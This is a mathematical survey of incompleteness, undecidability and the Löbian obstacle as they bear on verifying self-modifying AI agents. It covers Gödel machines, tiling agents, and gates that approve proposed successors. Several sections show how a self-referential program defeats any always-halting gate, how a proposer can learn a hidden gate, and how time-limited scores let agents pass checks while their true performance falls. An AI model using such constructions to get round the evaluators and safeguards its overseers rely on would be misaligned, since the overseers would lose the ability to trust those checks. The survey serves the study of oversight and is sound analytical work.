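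The problem is how one describes the theory at stage ω. A simplified version of Turing's trick uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while testing even numbers in order, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if it finds a counterexample. Call the theory it lists T. If the conjecture is true, T has exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic proves that a counterexample would make T inconsistent, so adding the axiom "T is consistent" gives an immediate proof of the conjecture.

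Nobody learns anything about the conjecture this way, because knowing that the new axiom is true requires already knowing that the conjecture is true. The example also shows that Con(T) depends on how T is described as well as on which axioms it has. Two programs can list the same axioms and still give consistency statements of very different strength, so a reviewer who approves a theory under one description has not approved it under the other.

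### Systems that do prove their own consistency

The logician Stephen Kleene showed that one can write a sentence that means "no contradiction follows from Peano arithmetic together with this sentence". Adding it to Peano arithmetic as an axiom produces a system that proves its own consistency in one line, so by the second incompleteness theorem the system is inconsistent. Adding Con(PA) was harmless because that axiom concerns only the old system, not the extended one.

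The shortcut does work for some theories that are weak enough. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, constructed consistent theories that contain such an axiom. They use subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication. Their main limitation is that they do not prove that every two numbers have a product, though the product of any particular numbers may well exist.

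Roughly, multiplication matters because repeated squaring soon reaches numbers with exponentially many digits, and the argument for the second theorem needs numbers of that size to code long proofs. How much else has to go depends on which proofs the theory rules out:

- Some methods of proof never use a lemma, so that every formula in a proof is part of the statement being proved. A theory can prove that no contradiction has a proof of this kind and still have addition for all numbers.
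- Ordinary proofs, in which one may prove a lemma and then use it, are often far shorter. To rule out contradictions with ordinary proofs, Willard's theories also give up the claim that every two numbers have a sum.

In the second case the theory does not even prove that every number has a next one. Willard reports a theorem of Robert Solovay's showing that adding that statement can't repair the theory. Pavel Pudlák had already shown that no consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

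Willard's theories can still include, in translated form, every theorem of Peano arithmetic of the form "every number passes some mechanical check". They are therefore stronger than they sound, although Willard himself calls them awkward. However, such a theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent, since the consistency statement is one of its axioms. The reason to believe that statement is Willard's argument for it in a stronger theory.

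### Consistency up to a given length

Nobody can write a proof of unlimited length, so it might be enough to know that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, for some very large n. A consistent theory can prove this for any particular n with a proof that checks every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

Pudlák showed in 1986 that many theories have much shorter proofs of the statement "no contradiction in this theory has a proof of at most n symbols", with length bounded by a polynomial in n. According to Grobner, the theory must be sequential, which means roughly that it can code finite lists of the objects it is about, and its axioms must be presented in a suitable way. Peano arithmetic and the standard set theory ZF both qualify. For sequential theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák sharpened the bounds in 1987, showing that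 the shortest proof has at most a constant times n symbols and at least a constant times n/(log n)².

The lower bound means that such a proof is almost as long as the longest proofs it covers. A theory can rule out contradictions in its own short proofs with a proof of manageable length, but to cover all proofs up to a length that no computer will ever reach, it would need a proof too long to write down. A stronger theory that proves Con(T) needs only a few more lines to cover any n.

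Proofs may also have to be much longer for a stronger successor. Pudlák conjectured that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about T with Con(T) added. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov found that Peano arithmetic does have polynomial-length proofs for a smaller extension, which adds slow consistency, a weakened form of Con(PA).

### Artemov's scheme

Sergei Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves its own consistency and that logicians have read too much into the second incompleteness theorem. He first made this claim in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and gave a shorter, revised version in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). He accepts that PA cannot prove the formula Con(PA), but claims that this formula is the wrong way to express consistency.

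Artemov treats consistency as a series of statements, one for each number n, that n is not the code of a derivation of a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves each one by calculation. To prove the whole series, he requires a mechanical procedure, the selector, that produces a proof of the n-th statement for each n, and a proof in Peano arithmetic that the selector always succeeds. He points out that mathematicians already prove schemes this way, for instance when they show that a stronger form of induction holds for every formula.

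His selector uses the partial truth predicates. Given a derivation, it picks a truth predicate that covers the most complex formula in it, then constructs a proof that every line of the derivation is true in this sense. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The selector chooses an invariant for each derivation because no single invariant that arithmetic can express works for all of them.

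Artemov objects to Con(PA) because its "for all x" can range over more than the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic also has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Con(PA) is false in some of these models because an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no finite derivation. Artemov holds that such elements are irrelevant to whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

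Critics replied on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objected that results about schemes of this kind were long known and brought no new philosophical insight, though he said he had not worked through the details. Richard Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, raised a more specific problem. Heck showed that a weak part of Peano arithmetic proves the statement "for every n, T proves that n is not the code of a contradiction" for every theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, even for Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 as an axiom. If T is consistent, no n is the code of a contradiction, and T can prove this for each n. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including these statements.

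In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) answered that Heck had attacked a notion that Artemov rejects in his paper. Heck answered in the same exchange that the proof in the paper is simply an informal version of a proof of the rejected statement.

Artemov's 2024 paper accepts much of the formal point. It describes a trivial selector that checks whether n codes a contradiction. If n does, the selector derives the required statement from that contradiction. Otherwise, it confirms the statement by calculation. Peano arithmetic proves that this selector always succeeds. Artemov denies that it gives a proof of consistency, because it never shows that a derivation is free of contradiction. He says a real proof must begin as a meaningful mathematical argument, which the formal version then transcribes. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) responds to the complaint that this brings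 in informal judgement. It argues that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also relies on such judgement, since someone has to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's variant does not.

That reply seems fair, but it means the formal result adds little. Gadsby explains that Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when it proves Con(PA) → Con(W). If W is Peano arithmetic itself, this is "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it is consistent", which needs no proof. Only the informal argument about partial truth is persuasive, and only to people who already accept the axioms.

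Artemov also claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but the barrier that matters for self-modification remains. Grobner, who extends selector proofs to ZF and many other theories, notes that they do not allow inferring A from "A is provable", so Löb's theorem applies as before. Peano arithmetic also has no selector proof of the consistency of PA₁, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed. By Gadsby's criterion, such a proof would require Peano arithmetic to prove Con(PA) → Con(PA₁). PA₁ has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

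### Complete, decidable and still expensive

Giving up enough arithmetic removes incompleteness. In Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition without multiplication, one can state that every number is even or odd, but there is no formula for "x is prime". The theory is complete and decidable, so neither of Gödel's incompleteness theorems applies to it.

Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n, for every sufficiently large n. Adding a fixed number of symbols to the statement squares this lower bound. The bound holds because short formulas can define multiplication for numbers up to an enormous limit, even though the language has no multiplication sign, and can use it to describe very long computations.

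Choosing better axioms would not help, because Fischer and Rabin's bound also applies to the length of the shortest proof in any complete axiomatisation whose axioms are easy to recognise. Even the shortest proofs of some fairly short true statements in Presburger arithmetic are therefore too long for anyone to write down.

These are worst cases, and many useful statements are much easier to decide. Program verifiers often need to decide only statements without "for all" or "there is", such as whether some whole numbers satisfy a given list of inequalities. This is NP-complete, which means a machine can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Solvers still routinely handle large instances.

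## What undecidability says about checking programs and their modifications

Gödel's theorems limit what a theory can prove, in particular about itself. A related theorem shows that no mechanical procedure, however strong the theory it relies on, can tell correctly, for every program, whether it behaves as it should. This theorem concerns only procedures that have to be right about every program, so it does not show that nobody can verify an advanced AI system, or keep one verified while it modifies itself, although some researchers draw that conclusion.

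### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property concerns what programs compute if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. An example is the property of never printing a 7. The theorem does not cover the property of having fewer than a thousand lines, because that depends on the program's text, and we can decide it by counting.

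The proof shows that a procedure for deciding such a property would also solve the halting problem. Take a property that some program Q has and that a program which runs forever on every input lacks. (If the endless program has the property, apply the argument to the opposite property.) To find out whether a program X halts on an input w, write a new program that does two things on any input y:

- Run X on w and discard the result.
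- Then do whatever Q does on y.

If X halts on w, the new program computes the same function as Q, so it has the property. If X runs forever on w, so does the new program, and it lacks the property. We could therefore use a procedure that decided the property for every program to determine whether X halts on w. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input.

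*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to harm. Its new program runs X on w and then runs a routine that harms people, so it does harm if and only if X halts. Therefore, no procedure can predict for every program whether it will harm anyone. The paper concludes that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, is impossible in principle.

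### What the theorem leaves open

Only questions about infinitely many programs can be undecidable. For any single program the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial procedures, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer. Finding out which one requires a proof, and Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from finding it. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable despite the halting theorem and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs. But they argue that verification cannot work for a superintelligence, because its programmers would use a language that can express any computation and its input would be the state of the world.

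A program that can carry out any computation may still have properties that are easy to prove. Suppose a program runs any other program we give it and prints the output with every 7 changed to an 8. We can prove from its last step that it never prints a 7. Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, requiring a control strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. Their theorem therefore does not rule out a strategy that stops every harmful machine and some harmless ones.

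Undecidability does have a consequence for particular programs once we fix the formal system used for proofs. If a sound formal system could prove that each program that runs forever does so, we could solve the halting problem. We would run a program while searching for a proof that it never halts, and eventually either the program would halt or we would find the proof. So for every sound formal system, there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever. For Peano arithmetic, one example is a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. Proving that this search never halts would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which cannot be done within Peano arithmetic.

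### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply these ideas to gates for self-modification. In their model, an agent is a program. The gate examines the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and it must always return a verdict. The gate could be a test suite or an automated reviewer. Their simplest score gives a program one point if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and no points otherwise. q is an improvement if it scores higher than p.

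No gate accepts all improvements and nothing else. Let p be a program that outputs 0, which scores nothing. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, then q scores nothing, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores a point, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

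For this to work, q must contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, the counterpart of the diagonal lemma for programs, makes this possible. The gate must also always halt. If it did not have to, it could run q on input 0 and accept once q outputs 1, which would accept every improvement on this p and nothing else. But it would never halt on a q that begins by running this same gate on q, because each would wait for the other to finish.

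The result holds for any score that depends only on what programs compute, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues also formalise their main theorems in Lean. They acknowledge that, for gates, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they add a concrete program on which a given gate fails. They compare this program to AI systems that learn to satisfy an evaluator instead of doing the task. The comparison is limited because such systems usually exploit a particular weakness that a better evaluator might not have.

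### Search, chance and secrecy

No program can always find a proposal that improves on p, even if it doesn't have to judge every proposal. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher, which reads the code of a program that generates proposals. It must return a proposal that improves on p if there is one, and otherwise report that there is none. Suppose the generator's first proposal, q, runs the searcher on this same generator and outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 if it does not. Every later proposal is p itself. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the searcher is wrong. If the searcher returns p or reports that there is no improvement, it is also wrong, because q then outputs 1 and is an improvement.

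The searcher may return only programs that the generator proposes. If it could write its own, then for this generator it could return a program that outputs 1. So the theorem limits how well a procedure can choose among programs written by someone else, and a designer who writes the programs is in a better position.

Letting a gate flip coins does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and errs with probability at most 1/3 on each pair of programs. Because it always halts, it has only finitely many possible sequences of coin flips on each pair. A second gate could try them all and accept if the first gate accepts with probability at least 1/2. The second gate would use no coins and never err. No such gate exists, so the first cannot exist either.

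Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its verdicts. A gate that remembers earlier proposals also fails, because for each state of its memory some program defeats it. The theorems cover only mechanical procedures, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person, and they leave open whether people judge programs any better.

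### A score with a time limit

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the time and the number of proposals. A program gets its point only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The searcher considers only the first B proposals and skips any that the generator takes too long to produce. It runs each of the others for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher than p. This searcher always halts. Any program it returns is an improvement, and it finds an improvement whenever there is one among the proposals it considers.

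The program q is no longer a problem, because it first runs the whole searcher and so cannot finish within T steps. The searcher itself takes more than T steps, since it runs candidates for up to T steps each. Program q therefore scores nothing, and the searcher is right not to choose it. The method also works for agents that interact with an environment, under stricter conditions. There must be finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on the agent's computing time in each round, and probabilities and rewards that the searcher can calculate exactly as fractions.

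These guarantees concern only the score with the time limit. To show what can go wrong over many updates, Moser and colleagues construct a chain of agents that get faster at some tasks and fail at others. With ten tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Agent | Right in time (score with limit) | Right but too late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
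| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent immediately solve one task that it used to solve too late, and get another such task wrong. Only the gain affects the score with the limit, so the gate accepts every update. With 2k tasks, that score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate, and no one has to intend any deception.

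A single update could do more damage than the whole chain, because the gate would also accept a step from p₀ straight to an agent that solves one task within the time limit and gets the other nine wrong. But the true score can never fall below the time-limited score, since any answer that is right within the limit also counts as right without it. Safety requirements have no similar guarantee, because an agent that does nothing harmful in its first T steps may still do harm at step T + 1.

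Moser and colleagues suggest periodically testing the agent with a larger limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the test schedule. A stricter gate could require a proof that the new agent solves every task the old one solves. No series of updates could then lose a task, but the gate would reject an update that loses one task and gains a hundred.

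### What a sound gate gives up

It is easy to get just one of these guarantees, since a gate can be sound by rejecting every change or miss no improvements by accepting every change. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof, in a sound formal system, that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, works this way. Such a gate is sound, and it always halts because checking a proof always ends. But Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. This is because a machine could list all pairs of programs p and q for which there is an acceptable proof that q improves on p, but no machine can list all the pairs in which q improves on p.

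Under their simple score, the gate misses an improvement only when p, the agent being replaced, runs forever. If q outputs 1, a record of the run proves it, and if p halts with some other output, a record proves that too. A gate that required only a proof that q outputs 1 would accept all of the missed improvements. It would sometimes accept a q that is only as good as p, but it would never lower the score.

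For safety, the missing proof may concern q. For example, a program might check one proof after another for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, printing a dot each time and a 7 if it ever finds one. It will never print a 7, but a gate that accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic has to reject it. The loss is small, because a program that just prints dots does the same thing and is easy to prove safe.

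Program verifiers often make checking tractable by being conservative, which means they reject some correct programs. Suppose a variable x starts at 0, and each step either adds 2 or multiplies x by the result of some complicated calculation on whole numbers. To prove that x stays even, a checker can track only whether x is even or odd. Both steps keep an even number even, whatever the calculation yields. If one of the steps instead added the result, this checker would have to allow for an odd result and reject the program, even if the result were always even. The programmer could then rewrite that step, for example by doubling the result before adding it.

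### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, rely on this freedom to choose the program. They assume a judge, a program that approves or disapproves each output for each input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for an arbitrary AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They stress that this limit applies to arbitrary systems, and propose to start from components proven to have this property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, much as rules preserve an invariant in a formal system. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, all with the property.

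They describe two methods for a system that is certain to halt. The first is to test a neural network with fixed-size inputs on every possible input, which is impractical unless the inputs are very short. The second is to add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a default one it accepts. The filtered system then satisfies the judge whatever the network outputs.

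With the filter, a sound gate may have to give up very little. If the judge approves all of a program's outputs, the filter replaces none of them, and the filtered program computes the same results as the original. So whenever a machine can judge each output separately, every safe program has an equivalent that is easy to prove safe, though the equivalent also needs time to run the judge.

Some properties don't work this way. For example, a filter cannot make an endless program halt. No program that calculates how long each of Goodstein's games lasts can be proved in Peano arithmetic to always halt. A gate that required such proofs would therefore exclude every program for this function.

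Halting alone also doesn't make alignment decidable. For example, a program could take an input n, run another program X for n steps, and print something forbidden if X has halted by then. The first program halts on every input, but whether it ever prints anything forbidden depends on whether X ever halts. The inputs must also be limited in size, as they are in the neural-network example.

Loops cause a further difficulty, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of the same paper. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Judging each output separately also doesn't cover the combined effects of a series of outputs. The preprint suggests a counter that forces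 the whole agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. There would be only about 32 possible final states, so specialists could examine each one.

Melo and colleagues emphasise that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned. The filter's guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they regard defining the judge as the main difficulty in practice.

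### Carrying a certificate through self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) rejects this solution. He grants that exhaustive search can check one finite system that halts, but he wants a guarantee that covers all finite systems, because a system that modifies itself could turn into a different one. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. This result, too, rules out only a procedure that works for all sentences. Some individual sentences are easy to prove, such as the sentence that every finite queue with someone in it has a last person.

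His main argument concerns rules of self-modification, which are procedures that turn each program into its successor. Suppose a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and does not turn the endless program into a safe one. Suppose also that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes. He proves, by applying Rice's theorem, that no procedure decides for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. He infers that a procedure can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, and he no longer counts such a system as general.

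The theorem is correct, but the dichotomy does not follow from it. The theorem covers programs about which we know nothing, whereas someone who wants to extend a certificate already knows that the current program is safe. That knowledge can make it easy to decide whether the successor is safe too. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule deletes every output except the one for input 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so no check is needed.

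A small example contradicts the dichotomy. In it, a program is safe if it outputs an even number for every input. The rule adds 2 to all of a program's outputs, unless its output for input 0 is 0, in which case the rule adds 1 instead. This meets the conditions of the theorem, because the program that always outputs 0 is safe and its successor, which always outputs 1, is not. If we know a program is safe, we can find out whether its successor is safe by running the program on input 0. A system that starts by always outputting 2 will go on to always output 4, then 6, then 8 and so on. It never stops changing what it computes, and a short proof by invariant shows that it stays safe forever.

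Some rules do make the question undecidable, even for programs that we know to be safe. For example, a rule could treat half of a program's output for input 0 as the code of another program X, and add 1 to the program's output on every input y for which X halts within y steps. The successor of a safe program is then safe exactly when X never halts. But a designer does not have to permit such a rule. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a fixed set of changes, giving up some capacity for self-improvement. How much they would give up is an open practical question, and Rice's theorem does not help to answer it.

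He also proves that if a checker only observes a system's outputs for finitely many inputs at each stage, the system can pass the check by behaving well on exactly those inputs and still behave badly on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to a checker that reads the program. For example, the gate for proposed MIU rules counts the I's in two blocks of letters, and its result holds for infinitely many strings.

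That gate is also a counterexample to his claim that an adequate supervisor must be able to compute as much as the system it supervises. Rules that replace one block of letters with another can simulate any Turing machine. If we represent each of the machine's symbols by a block in which the number of I's is a multiple of 3, all the simulation's rules pass the gate. So people can keep adding rules until the system can carry out any computation, and a gate that only counts letters still keeps MU underivable. Few properties that matter for an AI system are likely to be so easy to check, but the difficulty then comes from the property, not from the system's generality.

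### Where a self-modifying program can go

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask what a program that rewrites itself could turn into. Like a self-reproducing machine, each of their programs contains a description of its own code. The program uses this description to simulate itself for a limited number of steps, an evaluator assesses the result, and a modifier outputs the code of the next program. They prove that a finite series of rewrites leads from any program of this kind to any target program. The series is "viable", meaning that every program before the last still works as a self-modifier of the same kind. Viability does not guarantee that the programs are safe or that each is better than the one before.

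The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. The modifier writes strings one at a time into the program's data section, shortest first, until it reaches the target's code. A different modifier, chosen for this target, then outputs that code as the next program. A program can also replace the part of itself that does the rewriting by storing the new version as data, transferring control to it, and overwriting the old one.

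The paper defines a rewrite so that a program's evaluator and modifier determine its successor. A program left to itself therefore follows a single path, and if its modifier always returns it unchanged, it never becomes anything else. So the theorem describes what someone could reach by choosing the evaluator and modifier to suit the target, not what a given program will become.

Zhang and colleagues infer that no safeguard in a program's own code is secure, because some viable series of rewrites removes it, and the same is true of the evaluator that protects it. They conclude that only something outside the program, such as hardware it cannot alter, can protect a safeguard unconditionally. But the series in their proof depends on an evaluator that accepts everything. If the evaluator instead rejects every change to itself and to the safeguard, and the program installs nothing without the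 evaluator's approval, then the safeguard and the evaluator both survive every rewrite. The proof is of the same kind as the one for the MIU-system with a gate. Outside protection is still worth having, since this proof assumes that the evaluator has no faults and that the hardware runs it correctly.

An evaluator that rejects every change to itself also rejects improvements. Rice's theorem allows an evaluator to accept a replacement that comes with a proof of soundness, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle if both evaluators rely on proofs in the same theory.

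## Idealised agents that must prove their successors safe

An agent that replaces itself only after proving the replacement safe must reason about another reasoner, which may use the same theory. Logicians and AI safety researchers study this in models that leave out nearly everything else about an agent, such as how it learns or perceives.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment by whatever method the designer chose. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the software would pay off. A rewrite may replace either program, including the proof searcher. The search starts from axioms that describe:

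- The hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- The initial software, bit by bit.
- Whatever the designer knows about how the environment reacts, which may be no more than a set of probability distributions that includes the right one.
- The rewards, the costs of computing and acting, and the utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

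The machine also has standard axioms for arithmetic, probability and strings. By Kleene's recursion theorem, its software can contain a full description of itself. One instruction reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

Before a rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem, which states that switching to the new software at a certain time has higher utility than keeping the current software. Keeping the current software means continuing to search, so the theorem compares the rewrite with everything the machine might still find. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison excludes rewrites that the current searcher would never find. His proof assumes only that the axioms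 are consistent, but it needs them to be sound, including those about the environment.

The utility of a rewrite includes the effects of all later rewrites, so the machine does not need a separate procedure for judging changes to how it rewrites itself. It may replace its utility function only if the replacement scores better under the old one.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time or memory. The search is also slow. It runs programs that write proofs, and each program's share of the time shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal up to a constant factor because a program's share does not depend on how hard the task is, and he expects early rewrites to reduce that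 factor.

### Whether it would ever rewrite itself

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, doubt that the machine could prove a target theorem. To show that a rewrite is better than continuing, the machine needs an upper limit on how well continuing would turn out. But if its theory were inconsistent, it could later find a proof in favour of any rewrite, and might by luck find one for the best rewrite. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its own theory consistent. They conclude that it can never prove an action strictly better than continuing.

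This conclusion seems too strong. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever. Suppose pressing earns one point per step and the current software does not press the lever. Suppose also that switching to a program that only presses the lever takes 2 steps, while finding another rewrite would take at least 100. Switching then loses 2 points, while continuing loses at least 100, however good the later rewrite is. The machine can prove that switching is better without trusting any future proof.

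However, that rewrite discards the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, and the objection does apply to that change. A faster searcher is better only if the rewrites it leads to are good. If the theory allowed a proof of a disastrous rewrite, a faster searcher would reach the disaster sooner. To rule this out, the machine has to prove that the target theorems it finds later will be true, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general. A machine with a limited life could try to prove this only for theorems whose proofs are short enough to find in its lifetime, but by Pudlák's bounds such an argument would be almost as long as the longest of those proofs.

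### A program that must accept chocolate

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) takes up a puzzle by an online commenter called cousin_it, which removes the environment and the utility function. A program is either asked whether it would like some chocolate, or given the source code of another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. We want the program to take the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, but every program in every chain of successors must take the chocolate too.

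Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from it by a finite chain in which each program accepts the next. Let T be a sound theory that contains Peano arithmetic. Let Bot be a program that takes the chocolate, and let it accept a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. Bot responds to four candidates as follows.

| Candidate | What it does | Is it good? | Does Bot accept it? |
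|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | refuses the chocolate | no | no |
| Last | takes the chocolate and accepts no successor | yes | yes |
| Copier | takes the chocolate and accepts only programs with exactly its own text | yes | yes |
| A copy of Bot | takes the chocolate and accepts whatever T proves good | yes | no |

The last line follows from Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose T proves that Bot is good.
2. A good program accepts only good successors, and Bot accepts whatever T proves good. So T proves, for every program Y, that if T proves Y good, then Y is good.
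3. Take Refuser as Y. By Löb's theorem, T proves that Refuser is good.
4. T also proves that Refuser is not good, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T therefore does not prove that Bot is good, so Bot rejects its own copy. We can see from outside T that this is a mistake if T is sound, because everything T proves good is then good. Bot therefore never approves a bad successor, but it does reject some good ones.

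Copier shows that an agent can easily approve successors that never change. The difficulty arises when the successor must judge new programs itself, using proofs its parent has not seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They called agents that approve successors much like themselves "tiling" agents, because the line of successors forms a repeating pattern.

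### Trusting a weaker theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a simple way round the problem, which Fallenstein and Soares restate. It uses a sequence of theories that starts with T₀, which is ZFC, the standard set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus Feferman's reflection principles, under which whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principles for T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

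Now let Bot₇ accept any program that T₇ proves good, Bot₆ any program that T₆ proves good, and so on. T₇ proves that any program T₆ proves good is in fact good. It therefore proves that Bot₆ accepts only good programs, and Bot₇ accepts Bot₆. After seven steps the chain reaches Bot₀, which can still accept Last or Copier but cannot approve another program that relies on proofs in any of these theories. Each Bot also refuses a copy of itself and every program before it in the chain.

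Each successor can trust fewer theories and prove less mathematics than its predecessor. For example, if T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ proves that all of Goodstein's games end, because T₀ has a proof for each starting number and T₁ assumes that whatever T₀ proves is true. Bot₁ would hand over to a successor that cannot prove the general statement.

Starting higher up only postpones the problem. A program that reasons in all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on combined can choose a successor with any finite index, such as Bot₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but the indices must then count down from that number. Using larger ordinals doesn't avoid this, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

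### Keeping the same strength

Numbering the theories upwards, so that each trusts the next, would remove the countdown. In the obvious version, however, T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its proofs into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts its own proofs, so it is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction, theory number n trusts theory number n + 1 only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Arithmetic can confirm this for any particular n by calculation, so each theory does trust the next. But raising all the index numbers at once requires the condition to hold for every n, which arithmetic does not prove, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. The chain of programs can go on forever without falling below an initial strength, but each program still does not approve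 an exact copy of itself.

The drawback is that each theory in the chain can prove that the conditions cannot all hold, because if they did, it could raise the index numbers and would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that set theory contains a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the theories are also consistent, but they are unsound because they prove this false statement.

This does no harm in the chocolate example, provided each program must answer the chocolate question within a fixed time. If a program is not good, a finite record then shows this through a chain of programs, the proofs by which each accepted the next, and a final refusal. A consistent theory that contains arithmetic could confirm such a record by calculation, so it never proves that such a program is good. An agent with wider tasks might well act on its false belief.

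Their second construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for all the agents. It adds a symbol κ for a number whose value the theory does not fix. For each statement about κ, it also adds the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves the statement, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they have no effect. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all the theorems, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1.

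In the chocolate example, a program is good for k steps if every program in any chain of at most k programs starting with it takes the chocolate. Suppose Bot accepts Y when the theory proves that Y is good for κ steps. Bot can then approve its own copy. The copy takes the chocolate, and any Y it accepts has been proved good for κ steps. By the new axiom, Y is good for κ − 1 steps, which covers the rest of the chain. Since the theorems hold for every value of κ, the programs Bot accepts are good for any number of steps.

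Bot itself cannot prove that last sentence. It can prove safety for only κ steps, and it is unclear what κ would mean for a real agent. If its theory is based on arithmetic, it also refuses a program that relies on proofs in set theory, although most mathematicians would trust such a program.

### The agent that always waits

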